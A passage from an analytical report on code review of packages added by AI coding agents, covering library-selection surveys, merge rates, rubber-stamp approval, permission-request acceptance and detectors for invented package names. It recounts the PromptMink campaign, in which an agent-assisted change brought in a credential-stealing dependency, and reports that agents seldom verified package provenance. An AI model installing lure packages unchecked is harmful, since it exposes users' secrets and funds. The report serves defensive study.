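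Even experienced developers recognised few names. Hamer and colleagues showed each respondent ten contributors, some of whom had worked on the same files as the respondent or reviewed code with them. In 41 percent of the 1,375 cases with such a recorded connection, the respondent had never heard of the person. A reviewer who is new to a language would presumably recognise fewer.

Respondents also said how closely they would review code from each of the ten. Of the 241 who answered in full, 148 gave the same answer for all ten. The other 93 tended to be less strict with well-connected developers. Hamer and colleagues measured connection with closeness centrality, which is roughly one divided by the average number of links between a developer and everyone else in the network. Moving from its minimum of 0 to its maximum of 1 predicted a change of less than one step on a four-step scale of strictness.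 Together, their measures of connection explained only 6 percent of the variation in these 93 people's answers. Either reputation matters less than people say, or a map of who has worked with whom is a poor measure of it.

The survey is also limited to one language, and only 14 percent of the people invited replied. Some respondents seem to have misread the question about the ten contributors and described how they review changes to their own projects. Hamer and colleagues invited only people who had worked with at least five others in the network, so the respondents were probably better placed than most programmers to judge a Rust package.

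A more recent survey of JavaScript developers had similar results. Peruma, Choy and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding npm Developers' Practices, Challenges, and Recommendations for Secure Package Development*, questioned 75 people who work on npm packages. Forty-nine used automated scans for security flaws, while only 29 reviewed code for security before publishing it. Fourteen said they never update or audit their dependencies. The most common obstacle was time, which 49 people mentioned.

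### How people choose a library

Reading code is one way to judge a package, but people who choose libraries say they consider many other things. Larios Vargas, Aniche and colleagues (2020), in *Selecting Third-Party Libraries*, interviewed 16 developers and then asked 115 others how strongly each of 26 factors influences their choice. The table shows eight of the factors, when the interviewees judged each one, and whether GitHub's dependency view would help a reviewer judge it.

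| Factor | Rated highly influential | When developers judge it | In GitHub's dependency view |
|---|---|---|---|
| Maturity and stability | 62% | Before trying the library | Only the age of the release |
| Ease of use | 55% | While trying it | No |
| Documentation | 51% | Before or during | No |
| Licence | 45% | Before | If available |
| Active maintenance | 44% | Before | Only the age of the release |
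| Security | 39% | Before or during | Published flaws only |
| Popularity | 30% | Before or during | Number of projects using it |
| Thorough testing | 11% | Before | No |

A reviewer who looks only at the pull request can see how popular a package is but can learn little about the factors developers consider most important. Some of those factors take only a few minutes to look up. One interviewee assumed a project was dead if it had shown no activity for a year, which anyone can check on GitHub.

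Ease of use is harder for the reviewer to judge, because developers assess it by building something small with the library. When an agent writes the code, the reviewer sees only the finished result, which may not show that the library was awkward to use.

Fourteen of the 16 interviewees said that the development team's opinions influence the choice of library. A colleague who had used the library before could save everyone time. At a bank, a security team inspected new libraries before anyone could use them.

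In *How do people decide?*, Tanzil, Uddin and Barcomb (2024) interviewed 24 professionals and found a similar process. Developers search for candidate libraries, compare them, review the choice with their team, integrate the library and then maintain it. One developer described asking colleagues first and searching the web only if the colleagues didn't know. Companies in regulated industries often required approval from legal or security experts.

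Some developers in a hurry take whatever package is familiar or easy to install, without reviewing it or planning how to maintain it. Tanzil and colleagues call this pattern "Just Do It" and found it most common in young companies and in urgent repairs. An earlier survey, summarised in *Is ChatGPT a Good Software Librarian?* (2024), found that developers generally chose libraries that met their immediate need, without any particular rationale.

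These results conflict less than they seem to. Most people shown a list of 26 sensible factors will agree that many of them matter, whether or not they consider them when they are in a hurry. Larios Vargas and colleagues themselves describe selection as often ad hoc. They also recruited participants through their own contacts and social media, so the percentages show only roughly what developers value and are a poor guide to what they do.

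### What reviewers say about dependencies

Review comments show what reviewers do, at least when they write something down. Haider and Zimmermann (2026), in *Understanding Dominant Themes in Reviewing Agentic AI-authored Code*, used a language model to sort 19,007 comments on agents' pull requests by subject. About 38.5 percent concerned whether the code did the right thing, 3.3 percent (roughly 630 comments) concerned dependencies, modules and imports, and 2.9 percent concerned security.

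The 630 review comments in the dependency category are not obviously too few. *A Study of Library Usage in Agent-Authored Pull Requests* found that only 1.3 percent of agent-authored pull requests add a dependency, and even if the true figure is a few percent, reviewers don't seem to ignore the subject. But the category also includes tidying import statements, which are far more common than new packages, so most of the comments could have nothing to do with whether the project should have a package at all. The model's labels matched a person's on 79 percent of a sample, and Haider and Zimmermann had no human-written pull requests for comparison.

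The comments came from 3,162 pull requests, less than a tenth of the 33,596 in the collection. We can't assume that reviewers were content with the rest. *Reviewing Beyond the Change* (2026) cites a study in which most rejected agent pull requests closed without a comment on a specific line, so a reviewer could have rejected an unfamiliar package without recording why. It also reports that automated reviewers appear more often on agents' pull requests than on people's, so some of the comments Haider and Zimmermann counted may have come from automated reviewers.

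### When a proxy signal works

A proxy signal is useful if good packages have it more often than bad ones. This usually requires the signal to be connected to quality and hard to fake.

Suppose, using invented numbers throughout, that 100 of 10,000 unfamiliar packages are bad. A signal appears on 80 percent of the good packages, which is 7,920, and on 20 percent of the bad ones, which is 20. If a reviewer accepts only packages with the signal, about 0.25 percent of those they accept will be bad, instead of 1 percent. Now suppose attackers learn to fake the signal, so that 80 percent of the bad packages have it too. Of the 8,000 packages with the signal, 80 are now bad, which is 1 percent again. Relying on the signal is then no safer than picking packages at random, though the reviewer may well feel safer.

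Popularity is linked to quality, so it is a good reason to prefer a package, other things being equal. Popular packages have more users to notice faults, and *DCI* (2026), a proposal for scoring packages, cites a finding that they get security fixes 32 percent faster.

A package's popularity is a poor reason to think that anyone has checked its code. Imtiaz and Williams asked maintainers of heavily downloaded packages how often they required a code review for new contributions. Only 12.5 percent always did, and 28.2 percent rarely or never did. Popularity is also weak evidence about the latest version. Peruma and colleagues recount how, in September 2025, attackers tricked a maintainer into giving up access to an npm account and published malicious versions of 18 popular packages. The packages' download counts were genuine but came from earlier versions.

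It also matters how a reviewer measures popularity. The developers whom Larios Vargas and colleagues interviewed judged it by stars, downloads or the number of other packages that depend on a library. *What are the characteristics of highly-selected packages?* (2022) cites a comparison of nine such measures across npm packages, which found that they were not strongly correlated, so a package can look popular by one measure and obscure by another. Downloads may be the weakest measure, since automated systems download packages too, and even Lanyado's empty test package received thousands of downloads.

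An author's reputation is harder to fake. Hamer and colleagues point out that bots can give an account more followers, whereas building a record of accepted contributions requires other developers' approval. But a patient attacker can earn that approval. The back door that Andres Freund found in liblzma came from someone who had become a maintainer of the project after a campaign of pressure on the original maintainer. Attackers can also steal the account of someone with a good reputation.

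A signal that nearly every package has does little to help a reviewer choose between them, even if nobody fakes it. *DCI* found that security measures hardly distinguished one high-quality package from another. A reviewer choosing among well-maintained packages would learn more from how each project tests changes and manages its own dependencies.

### The PromptMink case

The security company ReversingLabs gave the name PromptMink to a family of malicious packages. The campaign is a useful test of these signals because a coding agent seems to have helped add one of the packages to a real project. *Claude adds malware to crypto agent* (Pezo, 2026) describes a change made on 28 February 2026 to an automated cryptocurrency trading program. The change added a package with functions for working with a cryptocurrency platform, and the record of the change listed Claude Opus as a co-author. The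 added package contained no malicious code, but it depended on a second package that posed as a routine data validation tool while it stole passwords and keys, which gave the attackers access to users' funds.

Several signals that developers rely on would have favoured the added package. It was already about five months old. It had recent releases, which normally suggest that somebody is maintaining a package, but the attackers had used at least one release to switch to a new malicious dependency after npm removed the old one. The packages in the campaign came with documentation that praised how well they worked. Most of their dependencies were packages with millions of downloads, but anyone can list a popular package as a dependency, so this took the attackers no effort.

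Good documentation used to take time to write, which made it moderately hard to fake. ReversingLabs found signs that the attackers had used a language model to write much of their material. For example, one package's documentation still contained a question from the model. If models can produce convincing documentation in minutes, a reviewer should give it less weight than the developers in the 2020 survey did.

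Other signals might have alerted the reviewer. A colleague who knew the field might have noticed that they had never heard of the package or its publisher. If few other projects used it, that would also have been a warning. ReversingLabs had been detecting malicious versions of the second package since October 2025, so someone who looked it up there could have learned this. But the reviewer would have had to check the added package's dependencies, and the attackers had separated the two packages for this reason. Whenever npm removed a malicious package, the harmless-looking one kept its history and reputation.

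Pezo's account does not establish whether a person examined the change before it was added to the project, or whether Claude found the package or the developer asked for it. The program seems to have been an entry in a programming competition, where careful review would be unusual. The case therefore shows that a plausible package can bring a malicious one into a project that an agent helped write, but it does not show that a reviewer looked at the package and was fooled.

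Pezo also reports that the campaign deceived coding agents more successfully than people. The evidence is thin, consisting mainly of this project and one other, in which an AI agent said it had used the same package. ReversingLabs sells tools for scanning packages, and the article recommends connecting them to coding agents, so the company benefits if agents look easy to deceive.

Pezo's comparison with older attacks is more convincing. Criminals have long tricked developers into installing bad packages. Deceiving an agent is much the same, except that attackers can test a lure on a model before they publish it, which they can't do with a particular human reviewer. And because many projects use the same few models, attackers gain more from faking a signal that works on one of those models than from faking one that works on a single developer.

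### Whether agents make much difference

If only a quarter of developers regularly reviewed incoming code, one could reasonably object that agents change little, because reviewers relied on trust before and still do. Some had already stopped doing their own research. In interviews that ended in January 2023, one developer told Tanzil and colleagues that his team asked ChatGPT or Copilot to find packages instead of searching Google.

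The usual reply is that somebody used to know why the project had the package. The developer who made the change had compared a few candidates, used the library in an earlier job, or at least spent an afternoon getting it to work. A reviewer who had never heard of the package could ask and get an answer based on experience, so the reviewer was trusting a colleague's judgment more than the package itself.

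Reviewers seem to notice when code lacks a human author. Rahman, Alam and colleagues (2026), in *Plausible Is Not Enough*, asked 239 practitioners matching questions about reviewing pull requests written by people and by AI. About 53 percent had high or very high initial trust in code written by a person, compared with 15.5 percent for code written by an AI system. For AI-written changes, they put less weight on the author's track record and familiarity with that part of the project, and more on the expertise of the person who had prompted the system. Unclear ownership was a common reason to pause a review of AI-written code for 29.3 percent, compared with 14.6 percent for code written by a person.

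These are self-reports about code changes in general. Respondents may also exaggerate the contrast when they answer two matching sets of questions. Rahman and colleagues cite an experiment with 385 developers in which labelling a code revision as AI-written had no clear effect on whether they accepted it.

An agent could in principle make up for the missing colleague by checking the package more thoroughly than a person would, but there is some evidence that agents don't do this by default. Shan (2026), in *Do AI Coding Assistants Check Before They Install?*, gave AI assistants copies of six research programs to install. Most copies contained evidence of where the software came from, such as a digital signature or a signed record of how it was built. These signals are hard to forge, although they prove only a package's origin, not its quality. In some copies the signature or record came from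 the wrong source, which a check would have revealed.

Before deciding whether to install, the assistants opened any of this evidence in only nine of 1,920 trials, and they never ran a command to verify it. Claude Fable 5, the most capable model Shan tested, opened none in 50 further trials. Asking for approval before each command made no difference, but a script granted every request, so Shan did not test what happens when a person refuses. The assistants were also installing a program they had been given, and might take more care when they choose a package themselves. Still, a reviewer shouldn't assume that an agent has looked into a package's origin just because it could.

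The objection seems right about reading code. Few people did it, and a chosen package's dependencies went unread no matter who chose the package. The third premise is largely true on this point, but it was also true before agents. It is too strong if it means that reviewers can learn nothing useful, since popularity and a list of published flaws help rule out some poor choices, especially those that nobody has tried to disguise.

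The reply is right about teams that chose packages carefully. Their reviewers could ask the colleague who chose a package about their experience with it. When an agent chooses, the reviewer may have no such experience to ask about, and the agent's stated reasons don't replace it. The developer who prompted the agent could still get that experience by trying the package and one alternative before opening the pull request, though this would take up some of the time the agent saved.

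Agents make less difference to review when they replace a hurried developer who took the first library that worked, because that developer could explain little about the choice. An agent that prefers popular packages may even choose better. Agents also make less difference at a company where a security team must approve every new library, since the same experts will see the request whoever makes it. They probably make the most difference in teams that chose packages carefully but had no formal check, because those teams relied on the author knowing the package.

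## When approval becomes rubber-stamping

The fourth premise is that reviewers approve packages they can't judge, so their approval stops separating good choices from bad ones. Projects accept most of what agents send them, but that doesn't establish the premise, because a careful reviewer would also approve most changes if most were good. There is fairly strong evidence that reviews have become shallower as the number of changes has grown, but nobody seems to have measured whether reviewers approve bad packages as readily as good ones.

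### How to measure it

Rubber-stamping here means being about as likely to approve a bad change as a good one. To detect it, researchers need to know the shares of good and bad changes that reviewers approve.

Suppose reviewers see 10,000 choices of package version, and 246 of them, or 2.46 percent, have a known security flaw. Singla and colleagues found that rate among agents' choices. Suppose also that the other 9,754 are sound and that reviewers approve 95 percent of them. The approval rates in the table are invented for illustration.

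| | Reviewers catch no more bad choices than good ones | Reviewers catch half of the bad choices | Reviewers catch every bad choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sound choices approved | 95% | 95% | 95% |
| Vulnerable choices approved | 95% | 50% | 0% |
| All choices approved | 95% | 93.9% | 92.7% |
| Vulnerable share of what they approve | 2.46% | 1.3% | 0% |

If reviewers approve 95 percent of the vulnerable choices, these make up 2.46 percent of the approved choices, the same share as before the review. If reviewers approve only half, 123 of the 9,389 approved choices are vulnerable, or about 1.3 percent. Yet perfect reviewers would approve 92.7 percent of all choices and useless ones 95 percent, so an observer could not tell them apart from the overall approval rate alone.

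More generally, let g be the share of good choices that reviewers approve and b the share of bad choices they approve. The odds that an approved choice is bad are the odds before review multiplied by b/g. When b/g is 1, the review doesn't change the odds. In the middle column, b/g is 0.50/0.95, or about 0.53, so the review roughly halves them.

By this measure, a strict reviewer can be a rubber stamp too. Someone who rejects 60 percent of packages at random has a b/g of 1, and the project loses many good packages without becoming any safer.

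The measure is hard to apply to ordinary work because bad choices are rare. At a rate of 2.46 percent, only about 25 in a thousand choices would be vulnerable. Someone also has to identify the bad choices without relying on the reviewer's opinion, which is fairly easy for published security flaws but much harder for a package that is merely a poor fit for the project.

### Whether projects merge new packages less often

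*A Study of Library Usage in Agent-Authored Pull Requests*, by Twist and Zhang, gives the closest figure to an approval rate for packages that agents add. Projects merged 57.4 percent of the agent pull requests that added a dependency, compared with 72.5 percent of all agent pull requests in the study.

| Language | Added a dependency | All agent pull requests | Imported any library |
|---|---|---|---|
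| Go | 31.2% (5 of 16) | 82.7% | 72.1% |
| Python | 65.5% (131 of 200) | 76.1% | 65.0% |
| TypeScript and JavaScript | 66.7% (6 of 9) | 59.2% | 53.3% |
| C# | 46.7% (56 of 120) | 57.8% | 51.8% |
| All four | 57.4% (198 of 345) | 72.5% | 60.2% |

Only Python and C# have enough cases to take seriously. In both, projects merged pull requests with new dependencies less often than the rest, by about 11 percentage points. This could mean that reviewers are wary of new packages, which would count against the fourth premise. The gap in Go is very large but rests on 16 pull requests. In TypeScript and JavaScript, projects merged the pull requests with new dependencies more often than the rest, but there were only nine, so one different decision would have moved the rate by 11 percentage points.

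The mix of languages explains about three points of the overall 15-point gap. C# projects merge relatively few agent pull requests, and they account for over a third of the 345 that added a dependency but only 7 percent of the total. At the usual rate for each language, projects would have merged 69.6 percent of those 345.

The kind of change probably explains much more. A pull request that corrects a spelling mistake in the documentation is easy to merge and doesn't import anything. Pull requests that imported a library are a fairer comparison because they contain real code. At the merge rates in the last column, projects would have merged about 60 percent of the 345, and the difference from 57.4 percent could easily be chance. In Python, the two rates are almost identical.

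Codex had by far the highest merge rate in the Python projects that Mazloomzadeh and colleagues studied, and it made far fewer dependency changes per pull request than the other agents did in the data from Singla and colleagues. Pull requests with new packages therefore probably came more often from agents whose work is rejected more often anyway.

Projects seem more willing to accept a new version of a package they already use. *Security in the Age of AI Teammates* found that dependency updates had comparatively high merge rates among agents' security-related pull requests. Reviewers may accept updates more easily because the project has already decided to rely on the package.

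These rates don't show why a reviewer made a decision. A project may reject a pull request because its tests fail, somebody else has already fixed the problem, or nobody wanted the feature. An unmerged pull request may still be waiting for a decision. Review can also work without preventing a merge, as when the reviewer objects to the package and the agent replaces it before the merge.

The merge rates also don't distinguish good packages from bad ones. The most useful next step would be to find out how many of the 924 vulnerable choices were merged, which *Towards a Benchmark for Dependency Decision-Making* (Singla et al.) does not report.

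### Accepted and rejected changes compared

One study comes close to comparing approval of good and bad changes, although it concerns code quality instead of packages. *The Quiet Contributions* (Hasan, Rabbi and Zibran, 2026) examined 4,762 agent pull requests to popular Python projects that someone had merged or closed without comment. The researchers reconstructed each project as it was before the change and as it was, or would have been, afterwards, then ran programs on both versions to measure the code's complexity, general quality problems and security weaknesses.

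Accepted and rejected changes looked much alike, and Hasan and colleagues conclude that none of the three measures explains the decisions. Codex wrote 4,557 of the pull requests, and projects accepted 95.7 percent of those. The number of quality problems rose in 29.8 percent of the accepted Codex changes and 46.6 percent of the rejected ones.

We can calculate from these percentages that reviewers accepted about 93 percent of the Codex changes that added quality problems and about 97 percent of the others. They were twice as likely to reject the changes that added problems, but they rejected so few of either kind that the share with added problems barely fell, from 30.5 percent of Codex pull requests before review to 29.8 percent of those that projects accepted.

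That looks very much like rubber-stamping, but the problems were often minor. The two most common were duplicated code and overly long lines, and many reasonable reviewers would accept a useful change despite them. The sample also excludes every pull request on which a reviewer commented, and therefore many of the reviews most likely to have caught something. The comparison provides little information about security, because 98.5 percent of the changes left the number of detected weaknesses the same.

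### More changes for each reviewer

A reviewer might approve a bad package because there are too many changes to examine properly, because they trust the agent enough not to look closely, or because they can't tell it's bad even after looking closely. Each problem would need a different remedy.

The best evidence on volume comes from *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026), which analysed 196,212 pull requests at a mid-sized software company. They date from before and after June 2025, when the chief technology officer set a goal of using AI to double the number of merged pull requests per engineer within a year. The company roughly reached its goal. Active developers opened an average of 44.3 pull requests a month in April 2026, up from 21.2 in early 2025.

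The number of pull requests at the company more than tripled, but the number of people reviewing them grew by only half, so each reviewer had about twice as many to handle. The share of pull requests that a person reviewed fell from 89 to 68 percent, and the share that a reviewer commented on fell from about 39 to 21 percent. A typical reviewer still commented on about three pull requests a month, but approved roughly twice as many as before without commenting.

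Reviewers probably gave much of the extra approval with less scrutiny, since it would be surprising if their workload doubled and the changes they reviewed became faultless at the same time. An approval without comments can still be careful, because a reviewer who finds nothing wrong may have nothing to write.

There was no obvious damage. The share of pull requests that undid an earlier change fell slightly. After merging an AI-written change, developers were no more likely to open a bug fix in the same project within two weeks than to open a new feature. Mazloomzadeh and colleagues compared 2,275 merged agent pull requests with the same number by people and found that the agents' changes were about as likely to introduce bugs, or less likely. High approval rates may therefore be partly deserved.

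The steady rate of reversals could mean that the changes were good and needed less review, or that reviews had never caught many of the mistakes that lead to reversals. Automated reviewers also took over some of the work. Because a count of reversals misses many defects and maintenance problems, He and colleagues rule out only a sudden drop in quality.

Counting reversals would be an especially poor way to detect bad package choices. The malicious code in event-stream went undetected for months, and a package whose maintainer has lost interest may cause no trouble for years. Even a company that monitored its reversals carefully could accumulate such packages without noticing.

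In *Level Up! AI-Driven Challenges and Adaptations to Code Review Practices*, Newman, Bird and colleagues (2026) interviewed 24 developers at a large multinational company and surveyed 2,590 in the summer of 2026. One interviewee said that "lots of people just rubber stamp PRs." Asked how often they reviewed less thoroughly than they wanted, 35 percent of the survey respondents who answered said at least half the time. Forty-seven percent said this happened more often than before AI-assisted programming, and 19 percent said less often.

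In the same survey, 71 percent said their reviews now focus more on questions such as design and intent. That could help with package choices, since whether to depend on a package is a design question. But only 9 percent of those invited took part, and developers who find reviewing difficult may have been more willing to respond.

In a smaller survey, LeadDev asked 377 engineers and engineering leaders in the United States and Europe more directly about their understanding of AI-generated code. Kerner (2026) reports the results in *AI coding agents are reviewing their own code*. Eighty-two percent said developers still manually review most or all AI-generated code before merging it, but only 26 percent were very confident that they understood AI-generated changes as thoroughly as human-written ones. Fifty-eight percent said they understood the intent but not every detail, and 11 percent said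 they mostly checked that the code ran and passed its tests.

A reviewer can understand what a change is for and still be unable to judge the package it uses. The reviewer in the invoicing example knows that the program needs to read dates, but not whether this package is a good way to do it. Only 18 percent of LeadDev's respondents said reviewers regularly have enough context to judge how a change affects the wider system. CodeRabbit, which sells AI code review, sponsored the survey and benefits if human review looks inadequate. The answers are also opinions about how well reviewers understand changes, and a reviewer who is unsure of the details may still notice a serious problem.

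### Permission requests

Users of coding agents also make much smaller decisions, often dozens or hundreds a day. For a long time, Claude Code by default asked the user for permission before running a command or changing a file. In the invoicing example, the user might have had to approve installing the date package before any pull request existed.

Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* reports that users accepted 93 percent of permission requests. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) gives a later figure of 97 percent. Neither figure shows that users were careless, since most commands are safe. The figures also leave out many commands that users had already allowed to run without asking. In June 2026, about half of the active users of the command-line version had written a rule allowing this for some commands.

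Anthropic also tested how people respond to dangerous requests. A research company gave 1,053 paid professional testers coding tasks in a test environment and replaced the text of one permission request with a clearly dangerous command. Approving it did no harm because only the text had changed. The testers refused the command in 143 cases (13.6 percent) and approved it in the rest.

Testers approved 86.4 percent of bad cases, a figure most studies lack. Real users approved 97 percent of ordinary requests, so the ratio of the two rates (b/g) is about 0.89. If reviewers were equally poor at catching vulnerable package versions, review would reduce the share of those versions only from 2.46 percent to about 2.2 percent. This estimate is rough because it compares testers with real users.

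Testers refused about 17 percent of the dangerous commands early in a session, but only about 5 percent after they had seen 50 or more requests. Unfamiliarity probably doesn't explain the drop, because the commands were clearly dangerous. Repetition is a better explanation, though the testers who reached 50 requests may have clicked quickly from the start.

The testers had less to lose than a developer working on a real project, so they may have been less careful. Anthropic also had a reason to welcome the result, because it was replacing permission requests with an automated check that blocked 89 percent of the same commands. Even so, most developers would probably have to be far more careful than the testers for approval to be a strong safeguard.

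Users rejected 39 percent of Claude Code's plans and 3 percent of its requests to run commands. General trust in the agent can't easily explain this difference, because the same agent produced both the plans and the requests. Plans come up less often, and they concern what the user wants done, which the user usually knows better than the agent. Some rejected plans may also have needed only a small correction.

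### Whether reviewers trust AI-written code too much

Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's advice without checking it enough. If it explained shallow reviews, reviewers would examine a change less carefully when they thought an AI system wrote it. Researchers can test this by showing people the same code with different authorship labels, which keeps the quality of the code and the number of changes constant.

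*Where AI Use Is Normalized, Author Seniority but Not AI Disclosure Biases Code Review* (Butler, Murphy-Hill and colleagues, 2026) reports an experiment in which 447 Microsoft engineers reviewed the same four pieces of code. For each piece, the researchers randomly varied whether the author was described as having used AI and whether the author was described as a junior or a very senior engineer. The AI label had no detectable effect on how the engineers rated the code or its author.

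Engineers rated the same code slightly higher for quality, readability and security when they thought a senior colleague had written it, so reviewers do respond to proxy signals such as the author's rank. Almost all of these engineers used AI to write code themselves and may therefore have regarded AI-written code as normal.

Older experiments found that reviewers distrusted the use of machines to write code. Butler and colleagues cite an experiment that Huang and colleagues ran before modern language models, in which engineers rejected code changes more often when they were labeled as machine-written. They also cite a study at a Chinese technology company, where reviewers rated engineers who used AI as less competent. Reviewers who did not use AI themselves accounted for nearly all of that effect.

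Khojah, Gomes de Oliveira Neto and colleagues (2026), in *Same Scrutiny, More Time*, measured attention by tracking the eyes of 32 software practitioners. People had written all of the code, but some parts carried a label naming a fictional AI tool. Participants spent more time looking at labelled code, up to 60 percent more when it was more complex. Their eye movements suggested that they read it no more thoroughly, and the researchers did not measure whether they found more of the faults planted in the code.

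In most records of real reviews, agents' changes get at least as much attention as other changes. At the company studied by He and colleagues, AI-written pull requests received about 9 percent more human comments than comparable ones by the same author in the same month. They took about 20 percent longer from first review to merge and were no less likely to get a human review. *Who Pays the Review Cost?* (2026) cites an analysis of 278,790 review conversations in which reviewers went through 11.8 percent more rounds on AI-generated code.

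These results are compatible with reviews at the same company becoming shallower overall. Reviewers gave each change less attention than before, but they did not give AI-written changes less attention than others. This suggests that the volume of changes mattered more than trust in the AI. The evidence isn't conclusive, because about 90 percent of the company's pull requests were AI-written by the end and the rest may have been unusual.

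The evidence from public projects is harder to interpret. Duma, Wróblewski and colleagues (2026), in *These Aren't the Reviews You're Looking For*, found no recorded review for 61.4 percent of agent pull requests in popular projects. But in projects with pull requests from both agents and people, a person visibly took part in reviewing 30.1 percent of agents' pull requests and 30.8 percent of people's, with unreviewed pull requests included in both totals. Maintainers can also inspect a change without leaving a comment.

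About a quarter of the human comments on agents' pull requests were instructions to an agent, such as a request to fix a failing check, compared with under 2 percent on people's pull requests. This doesn't necessarily mean that people were judging the code less, since an instruction can follow from a careful reading of it.

Pull requests that a person and an AI system had worked on together were even more likely to receive no outside review or comment. *On Autopilot?* (2026) found that this was true of 79.0 percent of those that were merged, compared with 59.9 percent of those that projects closed without merging. Reviewers may therefore be more likely to explain themselves when they see a problem. Of the pull requests that AI wrote alone, only 1.3 percent closed without any comment or review from the project's contributors.

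The labelling experiments give little evidence that trust in AI makes reviewers careless. But Butler and colleagues told reviewers that a person had written the code with AI's help, which left that person responsible for it. Neither experiment included an agent that confidently explained why its choice was good, as a coding agent may do when it adds a package. Reviewers seem more likely to rely too much on an agent's advice in that case than when they see only a label.

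Reviewers may also check more carefully when they feel accountable. Bodkin and colleagues cite experiments by Mosier and colleagues (1996) in which people who felt accountable for their decisions checked more and showed less automation bias. With agents, it can be unclear who is accountable. LeadDev asked who is responsible when one agent writes code, another reviews it and an automated system merges it. Forty-eight percent of respondents named the person who requested the change, and only 14 percent named the person who approved it.

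### Whether unfamiliarity makes approval worse

None of these studies varied how well the reviewer knew a package. The studies that isolate trust changed the label on a piece of code, and those on volume measured reviewers' workload or the number of earlier requests. Some reviewers must have faced unfamiliar packages, but nobody recorded when.

An experiment with 44 professional developers comes closest to showing that people can miss a problem even when they are motivated to look for it. For *Understanding the Impact of AI Code Assistants on Security API Usage* (2026), they completed programming tasks involving security functions, with and without the AI assistant GitHub Copilot. Copilot helped them write code that worked, but nobody produced a fully secure solution with or without it. The developers knew that the researchers would assess security, yet many did not recognise that their finished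 code was insecure.

Reviewers who lack the same security knowledge might well approve the same mistakes, even with few changes to review. But the participants wrote code rather than reviewing it. The experiment also varied their access to Copilot, not their knowledge of security, so it can't show how much better an expert would have done.

Newman and colleagues interviewed developers who described changes that were hard to judge without knowledge of the area. In one, AI fixed a problem in an email program but introduced another that affected how nearly everyone viewed their mail, and the team noticed only after accepting the change. A reviewer who doesn't know the area can't learn what they need from an author who can't explain or justify the change. In the survey, 49 percent said they now encountered such authors more often than before, and 26 percent said less often.

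Agents may also make it harder to decide which changes need a closer look. One interviewee used to review less rigorously when the author had a record of writing working code, but now felt that every pull request needed as much scrutiny as an intern's work. A reviewer who has time for only a few thorough reviews could easily skim a one-line change to a manifest because it looks small.

An experiment could separate the three effects with existing methods. The experiment with 385 developers that Rahman and colleagues cite included correct and incorrect code changes under both human and AI labels. A similar experiment could show each reviewer good and bad package choices, including packages they had used and packages they had never seen. It could also vary how many pull requests the reviewer had already handled that day.

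If volume were the main problem, reviewers would approve more bad package choices later in the day, even among packages they knew. If reviewers trusted agents too much, they would approve more bad choices when the request came under an agent's name than under a colleague's. If unfamiliarity were the main problem, they would approve more bad choices among packages they didn't know, even when they had plenty of time and thought a person had made the choice.

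The experiment would not need to be very large. If reviewers approved half of the bad choices among familiar packages and 80 percent among unfamiliar ones, about 40 independent decisions on bad choices in each group would probably be enough to detect the difference. In ordinary work, where 2.46 percent of choices are vulnerable, researchers would have to follow about 1,600 choices to find 40 vulnerable ones for a single group.

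## Checks and rules that need no familiarity with the package

A reviewer who can't judge a package can still use a program to check whether the package exists, whether the chosen version has a published security flaw, how old the release is, and whether someone at the company has already approved the package. The program's thoroughness also doesn't decline over a day of repeated checks. Even together, these checks don't show whether the package suits the project or whether its publisher is honest.

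### Whether the package exists

The simplest check looks up each package name in the registry and flags any that isn't there. It may find little on ordinary tasks. In *Bayesian-Calibrated Detection of Hallucinated Package Imports in AI-Assisted Code*, Hillah, Richard and Hasnaoui (2026) ran six models on 189 Python tasks from a standard benchmark. After the researchers accounted for packages whose install and import names differ, the modern coding models almost never invented a package.

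The lookup happens after the model has written a name, whereas *PackMonitor* prevents the model from writing an invented one. A language model writes text in small pieces called tokens and gives each possible next token a probability. When the model writes package names after the installation command "pip install", PackMonitor compares what the model has written so far with a list of 706,618 names on PyPI. It then sets to zero the probability of every token that can't lead to a listed name.

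Suppose the list held only requests, requests-oauthlib and rich. After "requests", the model could stop or continue with "-oauthlib", but it could not write "requests-pro".

In tests, five open models from 2023 and 2024 invented between 3.25 and 8.39 percent of the packages they named. With PackMonitor the rate was zero for all five, as the design guarantees if the list is correct. Answers took 7 to 28 percent longer. The models' scores on a standard programming test did not change, but its problems don't call for installation commands, so PackMonitor had little opportunity to affect the scores. Retraining one of the models to avoid invented names had cut its score on the same test from 72.6 to 45.7 percent.

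The tests covered only installation commands in chat answers, not manifests or the work of coding agents. They also didn't measure whether the models named the right packages. A model that was about to write an invented name has to write a real one instead, which may be unsuitable. The list needs regular updates to include new packages, and each update would also add any invented names that someone had registered since the last one.

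### Registered names and package metadata

A detector can examine a package's metadata, the facts that a registry publishes about it, to catch invented names that someone has registered. The detector in *Names Can Hurt* (Raj and Sahu, 2026) first checks whether the package exists on PyPI. If it does, a trained classifier estimates whether it is suspicious, using eight features of the name, such as its similarity to a popular package's name, and two pieces of metadata: the number of maintainers and whether there is a link to GitHub.

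Raj and Sahu tested the detector on 300 Python requests, about a third of which they had designed to lead a model to invent packages. A small model, Llama 3.1 8B, answered first. If the detector flagged a package, the model tried again, and after a second failure a larger Llama model answered instead. The process ended with no flagged packages for 228 requests, or 76 percent. The larger model succeeded on only 14 of the 85 requests that reached it, partly because the two related models often invented the same names.

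Of the 179 flags, 89 concerned names that PyPI did not have and 90 concerned packages that existed. Raj and Sahu conclude that an existence check alone would miss about half of the invented names, which is probably an overestimate. At least 54 of the 90 flags concerned six names, including PIL, faiss and skimage, that programmers correctly use to import well-known packages, so some of the flagged answers may have been correct. The detector has a table of such names but uses it only for names that PyPI does not have, so that attackers can't exploit the table.

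A much simpler rule worked just as well as the classifier. It accepted a package if PyPI listed a maintainer or a GitHub link, and its average F1 score (a measure that combines missed cases and false alarms, where 1 is perfect) was 0.99, compared with 0.98 for the classifier. The test sets had only 2 to 12 invented names for each model. New, legitimate packages often lack both a listed maintainer and a GitHub link, so the detector could flag them for months. An attacker could also add a GitHub link, and Raj and Sahu did not test the detector against that.

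Hillah and colleagues also used metadata, but their detector gives a probability instead of a verdict. On 100 further prompts about obscure or invented libraries, it flagged ten pieces of code because of two real packages, with a probability of about 30 percent that something was wrong. Neither package was in a public database of known malicious packages. Hillah and colleagues do not claim that either is malicious, and both may be legitimate new projects, so a reviewer would still need to check them. A project could have a person review anything above 20 percent and block only packages above, say, 80 percent.

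### Whether the version has a published flaw

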